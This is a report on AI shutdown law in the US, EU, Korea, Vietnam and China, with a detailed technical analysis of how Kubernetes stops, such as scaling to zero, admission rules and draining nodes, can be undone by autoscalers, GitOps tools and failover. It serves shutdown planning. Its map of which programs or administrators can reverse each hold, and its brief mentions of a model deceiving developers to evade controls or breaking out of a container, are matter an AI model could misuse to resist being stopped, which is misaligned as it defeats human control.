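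One senator opposed the shortcut, but the Senate did not vote the idea down. The bill's prospects were poor anyway. A day earlier, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that the Senate had no timetable for voting on this or two other AI bills. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). In November, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) still described the bill as blocked.

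The House bill was in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would be in a stronger position in the next session, because Democrats won both chambers in November and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in the House. President Trump could still veto the bill, and before the election he threatened to veto Democratic legislation generally.

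Giella describes another bill in Congress, the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access. The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, sponsored by Sen. Bernie Sanders, would prohibit building systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

### How many laws contain a binding duty to stop?

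Perez examined forty AI governance instruments: national and regional laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. He left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only prohibit a particular kind of output. For each instrument, he asked whether it empowers a public authority to order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires a built-in capacity to halt. He also recorded whether the halt would apply to a running system, a service or its use, a product's availability on the market, or a model's development or deployment. He did not count measures that cut off a single user.

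Seven of the forty contain a binding stop provision, and only three of those apply to a running AI system.

| Instrument | What stops | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system in operation; separately, a model's or system's place on the market | Users' overseers for the first; regulators for the second |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | An intelligent information service in operation | The recipient of a request from a government agency |
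| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | A system after a serious incident | Its developer or provider; state agencies can also require it |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A violation, which may mean stopping a service | The operator, on the science minister's order |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Illegal content; in serious cases, the service | The provider; regulators |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | The service | The provider, on finding a major security threat; regulators |
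| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee's use of a system from which it has removed required disclosures | The provider and the licensee |

The proportion, seven in 40, depends heavily on which entries are counted and how they are grouped. Perez counts 13 similar state laws on companion chatbots separately. Grouping them as one entry gives seven in 28, and keeping only the national and regional entries gives seven in 16, including a voluntary accord that could not bind anyone. Under every count, only three apply to a running system. Perez doesn't claim to have covered every jurisdiction, so there may be other such laws or bills.

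### The three laws aimed at a running system

#### European Union

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a way for a human overseer to interrupt it, so that it halts "in a safe state". The organisation using the system assigns the overseers. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and education. Nothing in the Act gives a public authority the power to operate the stop control itself, and the Act doesn't define a safe state.

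Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those built into regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 14 already binds a particular provider therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal.

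Even when the duty applies, stopping an AI system need not stop the model it calls. Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring system that calls the model in the example deployment. If the bank's overseer presses stop, the scoring halts, but all 40 copies of the model keep serving everyone else. That is sensible if the fault lies in the scoring system, but not if it lies in the model. Perez also points out that a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, can take over the original provider's duties, so the responsibility for stopping the system may fall on a firm less able to do it.

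Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model underlying such systems to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal would probably end the public service in Europe, but the article doesn't require any server to stop, so the provider's own staff could keep using the model.

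#### South Korea

Korea's provision comes closest to an emergency order. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. An agency can make this request on the basis of imminent harm alone, whereas the US bill requires one of its listed incidents to have occurred first.

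Korea's science minister may only recommend that companies adopt an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could demand that a company activate something it never had to build. Perez doubts the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body is responsible for it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown but adds no power to stop a running system.

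#### Vietnam

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national instruments in setting out who is responsible for stopping an AI system. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall a system when a serious incident occurs, and must notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. A separate article gives existing systems 12 to 18 months to comply, but allows the authorities to request earlier suspension of any that pose a risk of serious harm.

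None of the three laws specifies which parts of a system should stop first or who may authorise a restart. In Vietnam or Korea, a company could obey an order by deleting its pods and then face a dispute over whether the pods that automatically replaced them put it in breach. The US bill would at least have the government check compliance.

### American state laws

Outside California, the state laws Perez surveyed mostly require companies to assess risks, disclose information or report incidents. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The act does not authorize the office that receives these reports to interrupt the model. Twelve states, including California, regulate companion chatbots, but none of them requires the operator to end a conversation. If a user expresses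 suicidal thoughts, the operator has to refer the user to crisis services but can let the conversation continue.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which is not among Perez's forty instruments, requires organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy, but does not require an off switch. It also limits state restrictions on the lawful use of computing resources to those that are necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Preventing deaths would surely be a compelling interest, but a Montana agency could have trouble defending an order to shut down a whole service if suspending one group of users would have been enough.

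Congress may also limit what states can do. Broadband Breakfast reports that, as introduced, the bipartisan House FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors proposed in November to preserve stricter state laws instead. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevented states from exceeding federal standards. Shutdown is not one of the three areas, so a state might still be able to require a shutdown capability but not an audit of it.

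### Who should be able to order a stop?

In June 2026, the US government caused an AI service to be withdrawn without a shutdown law, by using export controls against two Anthropic models. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, with no public consultation, according to Lawfare. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

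The best argument for a statute is probably that if officials will act in an emergency anyway, it is better for them to do so under published conditions, with a record and a way to challenge their decisions in court. Anthropic disputed the June order but, as Perez recounts, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

Supporters also argue that companies shouldn't be the only ones able to decide when to stop a system. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* compares the bill to keeping a foot ready at the brake. A company loses revenue and reputation when it stops its own service, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence. Perez finds that existing laws often leave the company to judge when it must act. Kennedy's bill would leave that problem in place, but it would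 avoid giving a political appointee the power to switch off a company's main product.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bill clearly gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. This is open to criticism because the Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and also rule on the company's request to reconsider. The bill also requires consultation, a report to Congress and access to an appeals court, but most of these protections would come after the service had been shut down.

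The objection about what an order would shut off is largely right, because the bill doesn't define its central term. Paul's worry about doctors also applies in a modified form. Few makers of prescription software would meet the bill's thresholds, but one that relied on a covered model would lose access to that model if it were shut down. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the section on emergency orders only requires that an order be proportionate to the incident. It doesn't mention the harm a shutdown itself might cause.

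The bill sets its threshold for acting too low, since it allows an order after a loss of control that harmed nobody. It also acts too late, because no order is allowed until a covered incident has occurred, even if serious harm is imminent. This delay is a limited problem, because a system about to cause a disaster would often be pursuing an unintended goal already. It would matter more if criminals were using a model to prepare an attack while the model worked as its developer intended. Korea's test of imminent harm handles that case better.

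Some critics reject the premise of these requirements. Bill Gates, quoted by Giella, said that AI systems do not yet take over computers and become impossible to shut down, and he favoured mandatory monitoring. His observation is a fair criticism of the more dramatic speeches, but a weak argument against requiring a way to shut systems down. Orchestrators restart stopped services whether or not a model resists, and monitoring does little good if the operator can't act on the results.

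The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues instead that the switch itself is the danger. The switch could be dangerous if an attacker learned to use it. Perez argues that any stop command needs to be authenticated, and that the system should also check that the sender has authority to require that particular stop. The House bill has no such requirement, although the department could add one in its rules.

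Perez's own proposal would extend the duty to every firm that controls a point where an agentic system can be halted. Each firm would have to maintain the means to halt it, and an agency could order those firms to act against serious, imminent harm. The agency would give reasons for each order and set conditions for restarting, and the order would expire unless renewed. This would fix several faults in the House bill, but firms that may have no contract with one another would have to cooperate, so they would need to agree on a plan beforehand.

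Perez's study of reported AI incidents offers some evidence that autonomous systems more often lack a technical means of stopping them than someone with the legal authority to do so. Among incidents involving these systems in which a stop was possible but absent, the means was missing in 30 and the authority in 5. For systems that did not act autonomously, authority was missing in 467 cases and the means in 71. The autonomous group is small, with only six software agents among the 30, and Perez regards the classification by autonomy as the least reliable part of the coding. The findings give modest support to first requiring a working stop for AI agents, as both the House and Senate bills would do, and then debating who may order it.

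## Does scaling a service to zero keep it off?

The simplest way to stop a service on Kubernetes is to set its number of copies to zero. This takes one short command and, unlike deleting the pods, changes the desired state. Whether the service stays off depends on which other programs can change that number. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler doesn't change a zero set by a person, but several other common programs do.

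### What the command changes

A field in a record called a Deployment sets the number of copies to run. Deleting pods leaves that field at 40, so the controller replaces them. If an operator changes the field to 0, the controller deletes the pods and does not replace them.

Scaling a service down only partway is much less useful in an emergency, even without an autoscaler to reverse it, because the controller chooses which pods to remove. Kubernetes first removes pods still waiting for a node, then those that engineers have marked for earlier deletion, then those on the nodes with the most pods from that service, then the newest. Kubernetes doesn't guarantee that it will follow these markings, so an operator who suspects one pod can't rely on a partial reduction to remove it.

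Making the server crash on startup isn't a good substitute either. The kubelet keeps trying to restart it, first after 10 seconds and then at intervals that double up to a maximum of five minutes, so the service would come back soon after somebody repaired the fault.

### From the command to the last process

The servers can keep running for a while after the count changes. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the API server first marks each pod as terminating and records a deadline, by default 30 seconds away. The kubelet runs any clean-up command the developers attached to the container, then sends the main process a termination signal. The process can ignore this signal, but a well-written model server finishes the answers it is computing and exits. At the deadline, the kubelet has any remaining process killed with a second signal, which a program cannot catch or ignore, and the pod's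 record disappears.

While this happens, load balancers stop sending the pod ordinary traffic. An answer that needs another 20 seconds will probably reach the user, but one that needs two minutes will not. New requests fail because the Kubernetes component that distributes them doesn't hold them while no pod is ready (Kubernetes 2026, announcement of version 1.37). Work in a durable queue stays there, and the service will process it when it comes back up unless somebody clears the queue first.

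Developers can lengthen the grace period to let long tasks finish. KEDA's *Scaling Deployments, StatefulSets & Custom Resources*, the manual for an event-driven autoscaler, describes a worker that is ordered to terminate 2.9 hours into a three-hour task, and suggests delaying termination until the work is done. That makes sense for routine scaling, but in an emergency it could keep a model computing for hours after the command. The grace period also starts over if the kubelet restarts while it is waiting.

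A pod count of zero doesn't prove that every process has ended, because the controller stops counting a pod as soon as it begins to terminate. Kubernetes can report terminating pods in a separate field, which has been on by default since version 1.35, and the operator should wait for that number to reach zero too.

Forced deletion can hide a process that is still running. The API server deletes the pod's record without waiting for the node to confirm that the process has ended, and Kubernetes warns that the process may keep running "indefinitely". Once the replica count is zero, deleting the remaining pods with a one-second grace period would be safer. The kubelet then kills the processes almost at once, and the records stay visible until it has done so.

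### How the standard autoscaler treats zero

The standard Kubernetes autoscaler runs every 15 seconds and, in the example, undoes a cut to 10 copies because its floor is 20, but it does not undo a cut to zero. If the count is 0 and the floor is higher, the autoscaler stops adjusting the service until somebody changes the count or the floor by hand. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* calls this "implicit maintenance-mode deactivation".

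This rule worked because the autoscaler could not scale a service to zero itself, so a person must have set any zero. Since Kubernetes 1.37, released in 2026, the autoscaler can shut down idle services and restart them when work arrives. To do this, it needs a measurement that exists without any pods, such as queue length. To distinguish its own shutdowns from manual ones, it records a condition called ScaledToZero whenever it scales a service to zero, and it later restarts only services with that condition. *KEP-2021*, the Kubernetes design document, puts the restart time at one 15-second cycle plus any delay in the measurement.

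Under the new rule, setting a service's count to zero as an emergency stop can fail if the service is idle and the autoscaler has already scaled it to zero. The count doesn't change and the ScaledToZero mark remains, so the documented behaviour is for the service to start again when the next task joins the queue. To keep it off, the operator would also need to remove the autoscaler or block new pods. The example deployment avoids this problem because its minimum count is 20.

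The design document also acknowledges that using zero to pause is confusing, and suggests that an explicit pause might one day replace it. A company that relies on the current behaviour should retest it after every upgrade.

### Other programs that can start the service again

KEDA checks a source of events, often a message queue, and starts the first copy of a service when something arrives. The standard autoscaler then adds any further copies. KEDA checks the source every 30 seconds by default, according to *KEDA Autoscaling*, a guide from the hosting company Convox. KEDA's documentation describes no exception for when a person has set the number of copies to zero, so an operator who scales down a service with work in its queue should expect a new copy within a minute or so. Stopping the service makes this more likely, because work builds up in the queue while the service is off.

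KEDA can take a service to zero and keep it there. An operator sets `paused-replicas` to 0, and the service stays at zero until somebody removes the setting. A similar setting, `paused`, is easy to use by mistake. On its own, it freezes the service at its current size, which would leave all 40 copies running.

Serverless platforms such as Knative can restart a service from zero when a web request arrives. A component in front of the service holds the request, triggers the start of a copy and forwards the request once the copy is ready. An idle service on such a platform normally has no copies running, and a single retry from a customer's program can start one. To keep the service off, the operator has to cut off the route that requests take or prevent new copies from starting.

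Many complicated applications come with a custom controller, which Kubernetes users also call an operator. Whether it leaves a service at zero depends on how its developers wrote it. GitLab, which makes software for managing code, had a controller that restored the expected number of copies whenever it ran, even after staff had deliberately scaled a component to zero for a backup. GitLab fixed this in a code change titled *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero*. Platforms for serving AI models often use custom controllers too, and the only reliable way to find out whether one keeps a service at zero is to test it before an emergency.

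A Kubernetes CronJob starts jobs at set times regardless of a Deployment's replica count, so a midnight batch job that loads the model will still run after the Deployment is scaled to zero. An operator can suspend the CronJob, but that doesn't end a job already in progress. Lifting the suspension can also start a missed job immediately if nobody has set a deadline for late starts.

### Tools that restore the state held in Git

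Argo CD and Flux, two widely used GitOps tools, have defaults that differ enough to change how long an operator must watch a stopped service.

By default, Argo CD doesn't react to changes made directly in the cluster. According to its *Automated Sync Policy*, when automatic synchronisation is on, Argo CD checks for differences every two to three minutes and applies each new version of the repository once. A service scaled to zero by hand can therefore stay off for days, then restart when a colleague commits an unrelated change. If the company has turned on self-healing, Argo CD tries to synchronise again after five seconds.

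Flux routinely corrects differences between the cluster and its declared configuration. Flux's *Kustomization* has no default interval for this, so the company must choose one. The minimum is 60 seconds. The manual's examples range up to 60 minutes for production, with a comment that this will undo manual edits every hour. An operator who watches the service for five minutes and declares it stopped could find it running again 50 minutes later.

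Either tool restores the number of copies only if the repository specifies it. The Kubernetes documentation recommends leaving the number out when an autoscaler controls it, because otherwise every update resets the count to the value in the file. Flux can also be set to ignore that field. Companies that follow this advice to make autoscaling work have also, probably unintentionally, made a service that someone manually scales to zero more likely to stay off.

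### The bare command in the example deployment

In the example, the Git tool ignores the number of copies. Suppose it checks every three minutes and traffic takes about a minute to switch to the second cluster, which has the same autoscaler settings and is idling at 20 copies. An operator sets the count to zero in the first cluster only.

| Time | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| First few seconds | The controller deletes 40 pods; new requests start to fail | Idle, with 20 copies |
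| By 15 seconds | The autoscaler finds a zero and pauses | Idle |
| 30 seconds | Kubelets kill any server still running | Idle |
| 1 minute | Off | Users' traffic arrives |
| 1 to 2 minutes | Off | The autoscaler asks for up to 40 copies |
| 3 minutes | The Git tool finds nothing to correct | Serving everyone |

The first cluster stays at zero copies, but the service is back after about a minute. The second cluster can grow quickly because the autoscaler's default settings let it double the number of copies every 15 seconds, although each new copy still has to load the model's weights.

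Running the command in both clusters would stop the public service, but nothing in either cluster marks the zero as an emergency stop. An on-call engineer who gets an outage alert may well set the count back to 40, and the cluster will accept the change. The forgotten test copy would also keep running, because it has its own record.

Deleting the Deployment after scaling it to zero can restart the service. The Git tool recreates the Deployment, and because the repository doesn't specify a number of copies, Kubernetes uses its default of 1. Since the count is no longer zero, the autoscaler resumes and raises it to 20.

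### Blocking new pods

A stronger measure is to prevent the cluster from creating the pods. Kubernetes has two tools for this, but neither stops pods that are already running.

A resource quota limits what a namespace, a named division of a cluster, may use. Kubernetes gives the example of capping a namespace's GPU requests at 4. A cap of 0 would stop any new pod that requests a GPU. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* cautions that changing a quota doesn't affect anything already created, so the existing 40 copies would keep running. The cap would also block new pods for every other GPU program in the namespace, and it wouldn't affect a test copy in a different namespace.

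An admission rule can be more precise. In Kubernetes, an admission controller is code that intercepts a request to the API server after the server checks who sent it and before it saves the result. An operator could write a rule that rejects any pod, in any namespace, that runs the model server's software. But an ordinary admission rule is stored in the cluster, so an administrator or a program with an administrator's rights can delete it.

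Version 1.36 introduced a way around this. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* describes rules that the API server loads from files on its own disk. The aim, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, is that nobody can bypass or change these rules through the API. In an example from Kubernetes (2026), a rule on disk rejects any attempt to change or delete an admission rule that carries a "protected" label. A company could install that rule in advance. In an emergency, an operator would add a labelled rule against the model server, and not even a cluster administrator could then remove it through the API.

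This is the strongest way to keep a service off from within the cluster, but in Kubernetes 1.36 it was an early experimental feature and off by default. It also requires access to the API server's files, which customers of a hosted Kubernetes service usually don't have.

A block on new pods shouldn't be the only thing keeping a service off. If the replica count is still 40, the controller keeps trying to create pods, and the service restarts as soon as somebody lifts the block. Setting the count to zero as well prevents that restart.

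### The example again, with every hold in place

This time the operator acts on both clusters. The times for human steps are guesses. A prepared script would carry out the first three steps in seconds.

1. At the start, the operator suspends synchronisation with Git, so that the Git tool can't overwrite what follows.
2. At 30 seconds, the operator adds the admission rule, or a GPU quota of zero. All 60 copies keep running, but neither cluster can add any.
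3. At 1 minute, the operator sets both counts to zero. Traffic that switches to the second cluster finds no server there.
4. At 1 minute 30 seconds, the kubelets kill the last servers. The operator checks that no pod is still terminating and that the GPUs are idle.
5. At 15 minutes, after a colleague's review, the operator merges a change to the repository. It sets both counts to zero and removes the instruction to ignore the number of copies.
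6. At 16 minutes, the operator resumes synchronisation.

The last step, turning synchronisation back on, strengthens the stop. While synchronisation is off, the zero in the repository has no effect on the clusters. Once it is on, the Git tool that would have restored the service resets the count to zero instead. If an engineer sets the count to 40 by hand, the admission rule rejects the pods and the Git tool soon changes the count back.

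The first step, switching off synchronisation, doesn't always work. A company with two clusters may generate the Argo CD settings for both from one template, called an ApplicationSet. According to Argo CD's documentation, switching off synchronisation for an individual application then has no effect, so the operator has to change the template instead. In Flux, a manual suspension doesn't last if the repository explicitly sets the tool to run.

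Step 5 can also go wrong if someone deletes the service from the repository instead of setting its count to zero. By default, Argo CD leaves a resource running when its file disappears from Git. Even with automatic deletion turned on, a separate safeguard stops it from removing an application's last resources. Flux deletes resources missing from Git only if the company has enabled that option.

### Training jobs

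A full shutdown under SB 1047 would also have included training, which scaling a Deployment to zero doesn't stop. A training run is usually a separate batch job that regularly saves a checkpoint containing the weights and other data it needs to continue. If the job's pods are killed, its controller creates new ones, and the training program, if written to do so, resumes from the latest checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, killing the pods sets training back by at most half an hour, plus the time to restart.

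Companies have good reason to make this recovery fast, because an idle training cluster is expensive. Kubernetes 1.36 turned on by default a feature that restarts all of a pod's containers in place, and the project lists AI training as a use. A job's developers specify an exit code. When a container exits with that code, the kubelet stops the others without a grace period and restarts every container in the pod. The pod keeps its identity, storage and attached devices. The restart happens even if the pod's general policy is never to restart.

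The holds described above do not stop an in-place restart. It creates no new pod, so the API server receives no request that a quota or admission rule could reject. To prevent such restarts, the operator has to terminate the existing pods. Suspending a Kubernetes job does this, and no new pods are created until somebody resumes the job. The termination signal may prompt the program to save a last checkpoint, which would help an investigation but would also let anyone resume the job with almost no lost progress.

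### Who can undo each hold

Few of these holds are latched stops on their own. Some can be overridden by other software, and others block new pods but don't stop running ones.

| Hold | What it fails to stop | Who or what can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Count set to zero by hand | Scheduled jobs, training, copies under other records | Anyone who may change the count; KEDA; some custom controllers; a Git tool that tracks the count |
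| KEDA paused at zero | The same | Anyone who may edit KEDA's settings; a Git tool that overwrites them |
| Synchronisation suspended | Everything already running | Anyone who may edit the Git tool's settings |
| Zero in Git, synchronisation on | Anything the repository doesn't cover | Anyone who can get a change into the repository |
| GPU quota of zero | Running pods, in-place restarts, other namespaces | Anyone who may edit quotas |
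| Ordinary admission rule | Running pods, in-place restarts | Cluster administrators, and programs with their rights |
| Admission rule protected from disk | The same | Someone with access to the API server's files |

Setting the replica count to zero in Git is the closest thing to a latch that most companies could use today, provided the deployment tool is set to correct manual changes. The zero stays in force until the repository is changed, and the repository records who made and approved the change. Adding an admission rule also covers copies that somebody starts outside the repository. Both clusters need the zero in Git and the admission rule.

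The weak point of this combination is control of the repository. By default, Flux applies changes with the rights of a cluster administrator, so anyone who can merge a change may be able to restart the service and delete an unprotected admission rule in one commit, without direct access to the cluster. A company can give Flux a more limited account. It can also require a second person to approve changes to the files that keep the service off, which would make the reset a deliberate act by someone with the authority to do it.

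## What do cordoning and draining machines stop?

Kubernetes has two standard commands for taking a machine out of use. Cordoning a node stops the scheduler from placing new pods on it but leaves existing pods running. Draining a node cordons it and then evicts its pods by asking the API server to shut them down.

Both commands are maintenance tools. Kubernetes' *Nodes* describes cordoning as preparation for a reboot, and Kubernetes' *kubectl drain* describes draining similarly. Someone who drains a machine to repair it wants the service to keep running elsewhere, and it usually does, so draining alone tends to move an AI service rather than stop it.

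### How a drain works

Suppose an operator drains one of the example's ten nodes, and that node runs 4 copies of the model server. The command marks the node as closed to new pods, then sends the API server an eviction request for each pod. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* lists three possible replies. Code 200 means the eviction is allowed. Code 429 usually means a limit set by the application's owner blocks it for now, and code 500 indicates a configuration error, such as two of these limits covering the same pod.

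Eviction terminates a pod the same way deletion does, so a long grace period also delays a drain. The drain command waits until the evicted pods are gone, so its success message is reasonable evidence that those copies have stopped.

Two safety checks can stop a drain before it evicts anything. If a pod keeps temporary files on the node, the operator must agree to lose them. If any pod on the node has no controller, the operator must add a "force" option. An engineer's forgotten test copy could easily be such a pod. Once forced off the node, it stays off because it has no controller to replace it.

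### What stays on a drained machine

A drain skips pods that belong to a DaemonSet, which tells Kubernetes to run a copy of a program on every node, often to collect logs or manage the network. According to Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node*, the DaemonSet controller ignores the cordon and would immediately replace these pods if the drain removed them. Skipping them is usually harmless, but a company that runs its model server as a DaemonSet can't stop the server by draining nodes.

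A drain also can't remove static pods, which the kubelet starts without instructions from the control plane. The API server holds only a "mirror" of each one. Kubernetes' *Static Pods* explains that if an operator deletes the mirror, the static pod keeps running and the kubelet creates the mirror again. Clusters mostly use static pods to run the control plane's components. An intruder who controls a node could presumably use one too, and the operator would then have to remove it on the machine itself or switch the machine off.

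Draining a node doesn't stop programs started outside Kubernetes, because they aren't pods. This matters if an agent has broken out of its container. New pods can also start on a drained node if their settings tolerate the cordon, or if their records name the node directly, which bypasses the scheduler.

### Budgets that can block a drain

Most 429 replies result from a pod disruption budget, which caps how many copies of an application may be down at once because of planned work. If the company's budget requires at least 36 of the 40 copies to be available, the API server allows 4 evictions and refuses the rest until replacements are ready. The drain command keeps retrying and, by default, has no time limit.

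If the replacements have nowhere to run, the drain never finishes. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives an example with three nodes. The administrator drains one node, but the next drain gets stuck because the cluster has no room for another replacement. The administrator has to add a machine to continue.

A malfunctioning service can be harder to drain than a healthy one because, by default, a drain may have to wait for an application's pods to become healthy before it can evict them. Kubernetes recommends a setting that lets a drain evict unhealthy pods anyway, and a company should turn it on well before an emergency. *KEP-4563*, a Kubernetes proposal for a new type of eviction request, acknowledges "many issues" with the current system.

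An operator who can't wait can bypass a budget in two ways. The first is to run the drain command with an option that deletes pods directly, since budgets don't apply to deletion. The second is to add a taint, a mark on a node that repels pods. As Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* explains, a NoExecute taint immediately evicts every running pod that doesn't tolerate it. Kubernetes records these evictions as deletions, so a budget shouldn't delay them. A taint can also remove DaemonSet pods, possibly including the one that collects the logs.

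### Where the evicted pods go

Draining doesn't change the desired state, so the controller requests a replacement for each evicted pod. In the example, every node is full, so the replacements wait for space.

Pods may not wait long for a new machine if the company uses a node autoscaler, a program that rents more machines when pods don't fit on the existing ones. Google's autoscaler checks for such pods every 10 seconds and creates the machines it needs in parallel, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot cluster autoscaler not scaling up*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertises in *Scale cluster compute with Karpenter and Cluster Autoscaler* that its Karpenter autoscaler launches machines in under a minute. GPU machines are often scarce, so pods that need them could wait much longer. Google Cloud's *About GKE cluster autoscaling* warns that the autoscaler can override any change an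 administrator makes to nodes by hand, and that it can add machines even to a cluster that has none left.

The main defence against the autoscaler adding machines is the maximum size of each node pool, a group of similar machines. According to Red Hat (2026), its autoscaler adds no machines if every suitable pool is at its maximum, if adding one would exceed a cluster-wide limit on nodes, processors, memory or GPUs, or if no available type of machine fits the pod. An operator could lower a pool's maximum to its current size before draining its machines.

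It's worth checking that every pool has a maximum size. Crusoe, an AI cloud provider, warns in *CMK Cluster Autoscaler Best practices and Known Limitations* that a pool missing from its autoscaler's settings can grow to 254 nodes. With 8 GPUs per node, that would be 2,032 GPUs.

### Draining the example cluster

The table covers cases in which demand keeps the service at 40 copies and the second cluster is not yet involved. If there is a node autoscaler, it may double the pool to 20 nodes. If there is a budget, it requires 36 available copies.

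| Nodes drained | Budget | Without node autoscaling | With node autoscaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 28 copies run and 12 wait | 40 copies run, 12 of them on 3 new nodes |
| 3 | 36 copies | 36 run, 8 of them on the drained nodes; the drain gets stuck | 40 run, after the 12 have moved a few at a time |
| 10 | None | None run and 40 wait | 40 run on 10 new nodes, after a gap |
| 10 | 36 copies | 36 run on closed nodes; the drain gets stuck | 40 run on 10 new nodes, with no gap |

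Only one of these eight cases stops the service in the first cluster. When a disruption budget and a node autoscaler are both in place, an operator can drain every machine the company has without users noticing, as the designers of both features intended.

Even in the case that works, the shutdown is easily undone. The 40 pods are still waiting in the queue, and if a colleague reopens one node, 4 of them start on it. Setting the number of copies to zero as well removes the waiting pods, but the drain then adds little.

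A quirk in the autoscaler may make draining all ten nodes look more effective than it is. In 2025 the contributor elmiko reported, in *CA potential for skipped node template info when a node group contains*, that version 1.33 of the Kubernetes autoscaler added no machines when every node in a pool was cordoned and the autoscaler had no separate description of a new node. elmiko had expected it to copy the description from a cordoned node. An operator who tested a full drain under these conditions would see the service stay down, but it might come back after a software update.

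### The second cluster

Failover to a second cluster undoes the one successful case, because cordons in the first cluster have no effect in the second. It also undoes scaling only the first cluster to zero. Kubernetes' documentation suggests switching to a complete replica cluster to avoid downtime during disruptive maintenance.

Draining 3 nodes probably wouldn't trigger a failover, because 28 copies would still answer requests. But if the health check that controls the failover measures response times, those copies might be too overloaded to pass it. An operator who wants to stop the service has to disable the failover or act on both clusters at once.

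### Automatic repair

Cloud providers also replace machines that appear broken, including some that an operator has deliberately disconnected or switched off. According to Google Cloud's *Auto-repair nodes*, Google's service treats a node as unhealthy after about 10 minutes without a good status report, then drains it and re-creates it under the same name. Customers can turn off auto-repair in Google's standard clusters but not in its more automated Autopilot clusters.

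A drained node normally still reports that it is healthy, so it does not trigger repair. But Autopilot treats a node as needing repair after it has been cordoned for about 10 minutes, so a cordon there effectively has a time limit.

Amazon's repair is slower. AWS's *Automatically repair nodes in EKS clusters* lists a delay of 30 minutes before repairing a node that isn't ready and 10 minutes for one with a faulty GPU. By default, no new repairs start once more than 20% of a pool's nodes are unhealthy. In the example, it would take three disconnected nodes to exceed that limit.

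### When the control plane is off or out of reach

Switching off the control plane would stop the controllers that keep bringing the service back, but it would leave the 40 copies running. The operator would also lose the usual means of stopping them. Kubernetes' *Troubleshooting Clusters* points out that nobody can stop or update pods through the API server while it is down.

Switching off the control plane could still work as part of a longer procedure. An operator could then shut down the machines directly, and no controller would replace the lost pods. But the database still specifies 40 copies, so the controllers would resume work when the control plane came back. That might happen soon, because Kubernetes advises companies to set the control plane's machines to restart automatically. Customers of a hosted Kubernetes service usually can't switch off the control plane.

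A control plane that is running but can't reach a node behaves differently. It can't tell whether the machine has failed or only the connection, and after a few minutes it arranges for copies elsewhere. These are the default timings for one node, with the providers' repair services turned on:

| Time without contact | What happens |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | The control plane marks the node's status as unknown |
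| About 6 minutes | It marks the node's 4 pods for deletion, and the controller requests 4 replacements |
| About 10 minutes | Google starts to repair the node |
| About 30 minutes | Amazon replaces it |

The instruction to delete the pods can't reach the disconnected node, so the old copies may keep running alongside their replacements until the connection returns or somebody shuts the node down. If an operator disconnects five of the ten nodes and the node autoscaler supplies five new ones, 60 copies could be running for a while, 20 of them beyond the control plane's reach.

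A cluster of 50 nodes or fewer stops evicting pods from unhealthy nodes in a zone (a separate section of a provider's region) when at least 55% of the zone's nodes are unhealthy. If all ten nodes are in the same zone, disconnecting a sixth crosses that threshold. If the control plane loses contact with every node, it treats this as a network fault and evicts nothing. Without evictions, Kubernetes requests no replacements, but every copy on a disconnected machine that still has power can keep running.

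### When acting on machines is useful

Cordoning and draining are most useful when only one machine has a problem, such as an intruder or GPUs that produce corrupted output. The operator can take that machine out of service while the other nine keep running, so hospitals that rely on the model would lose at most a tenth of its capacity.

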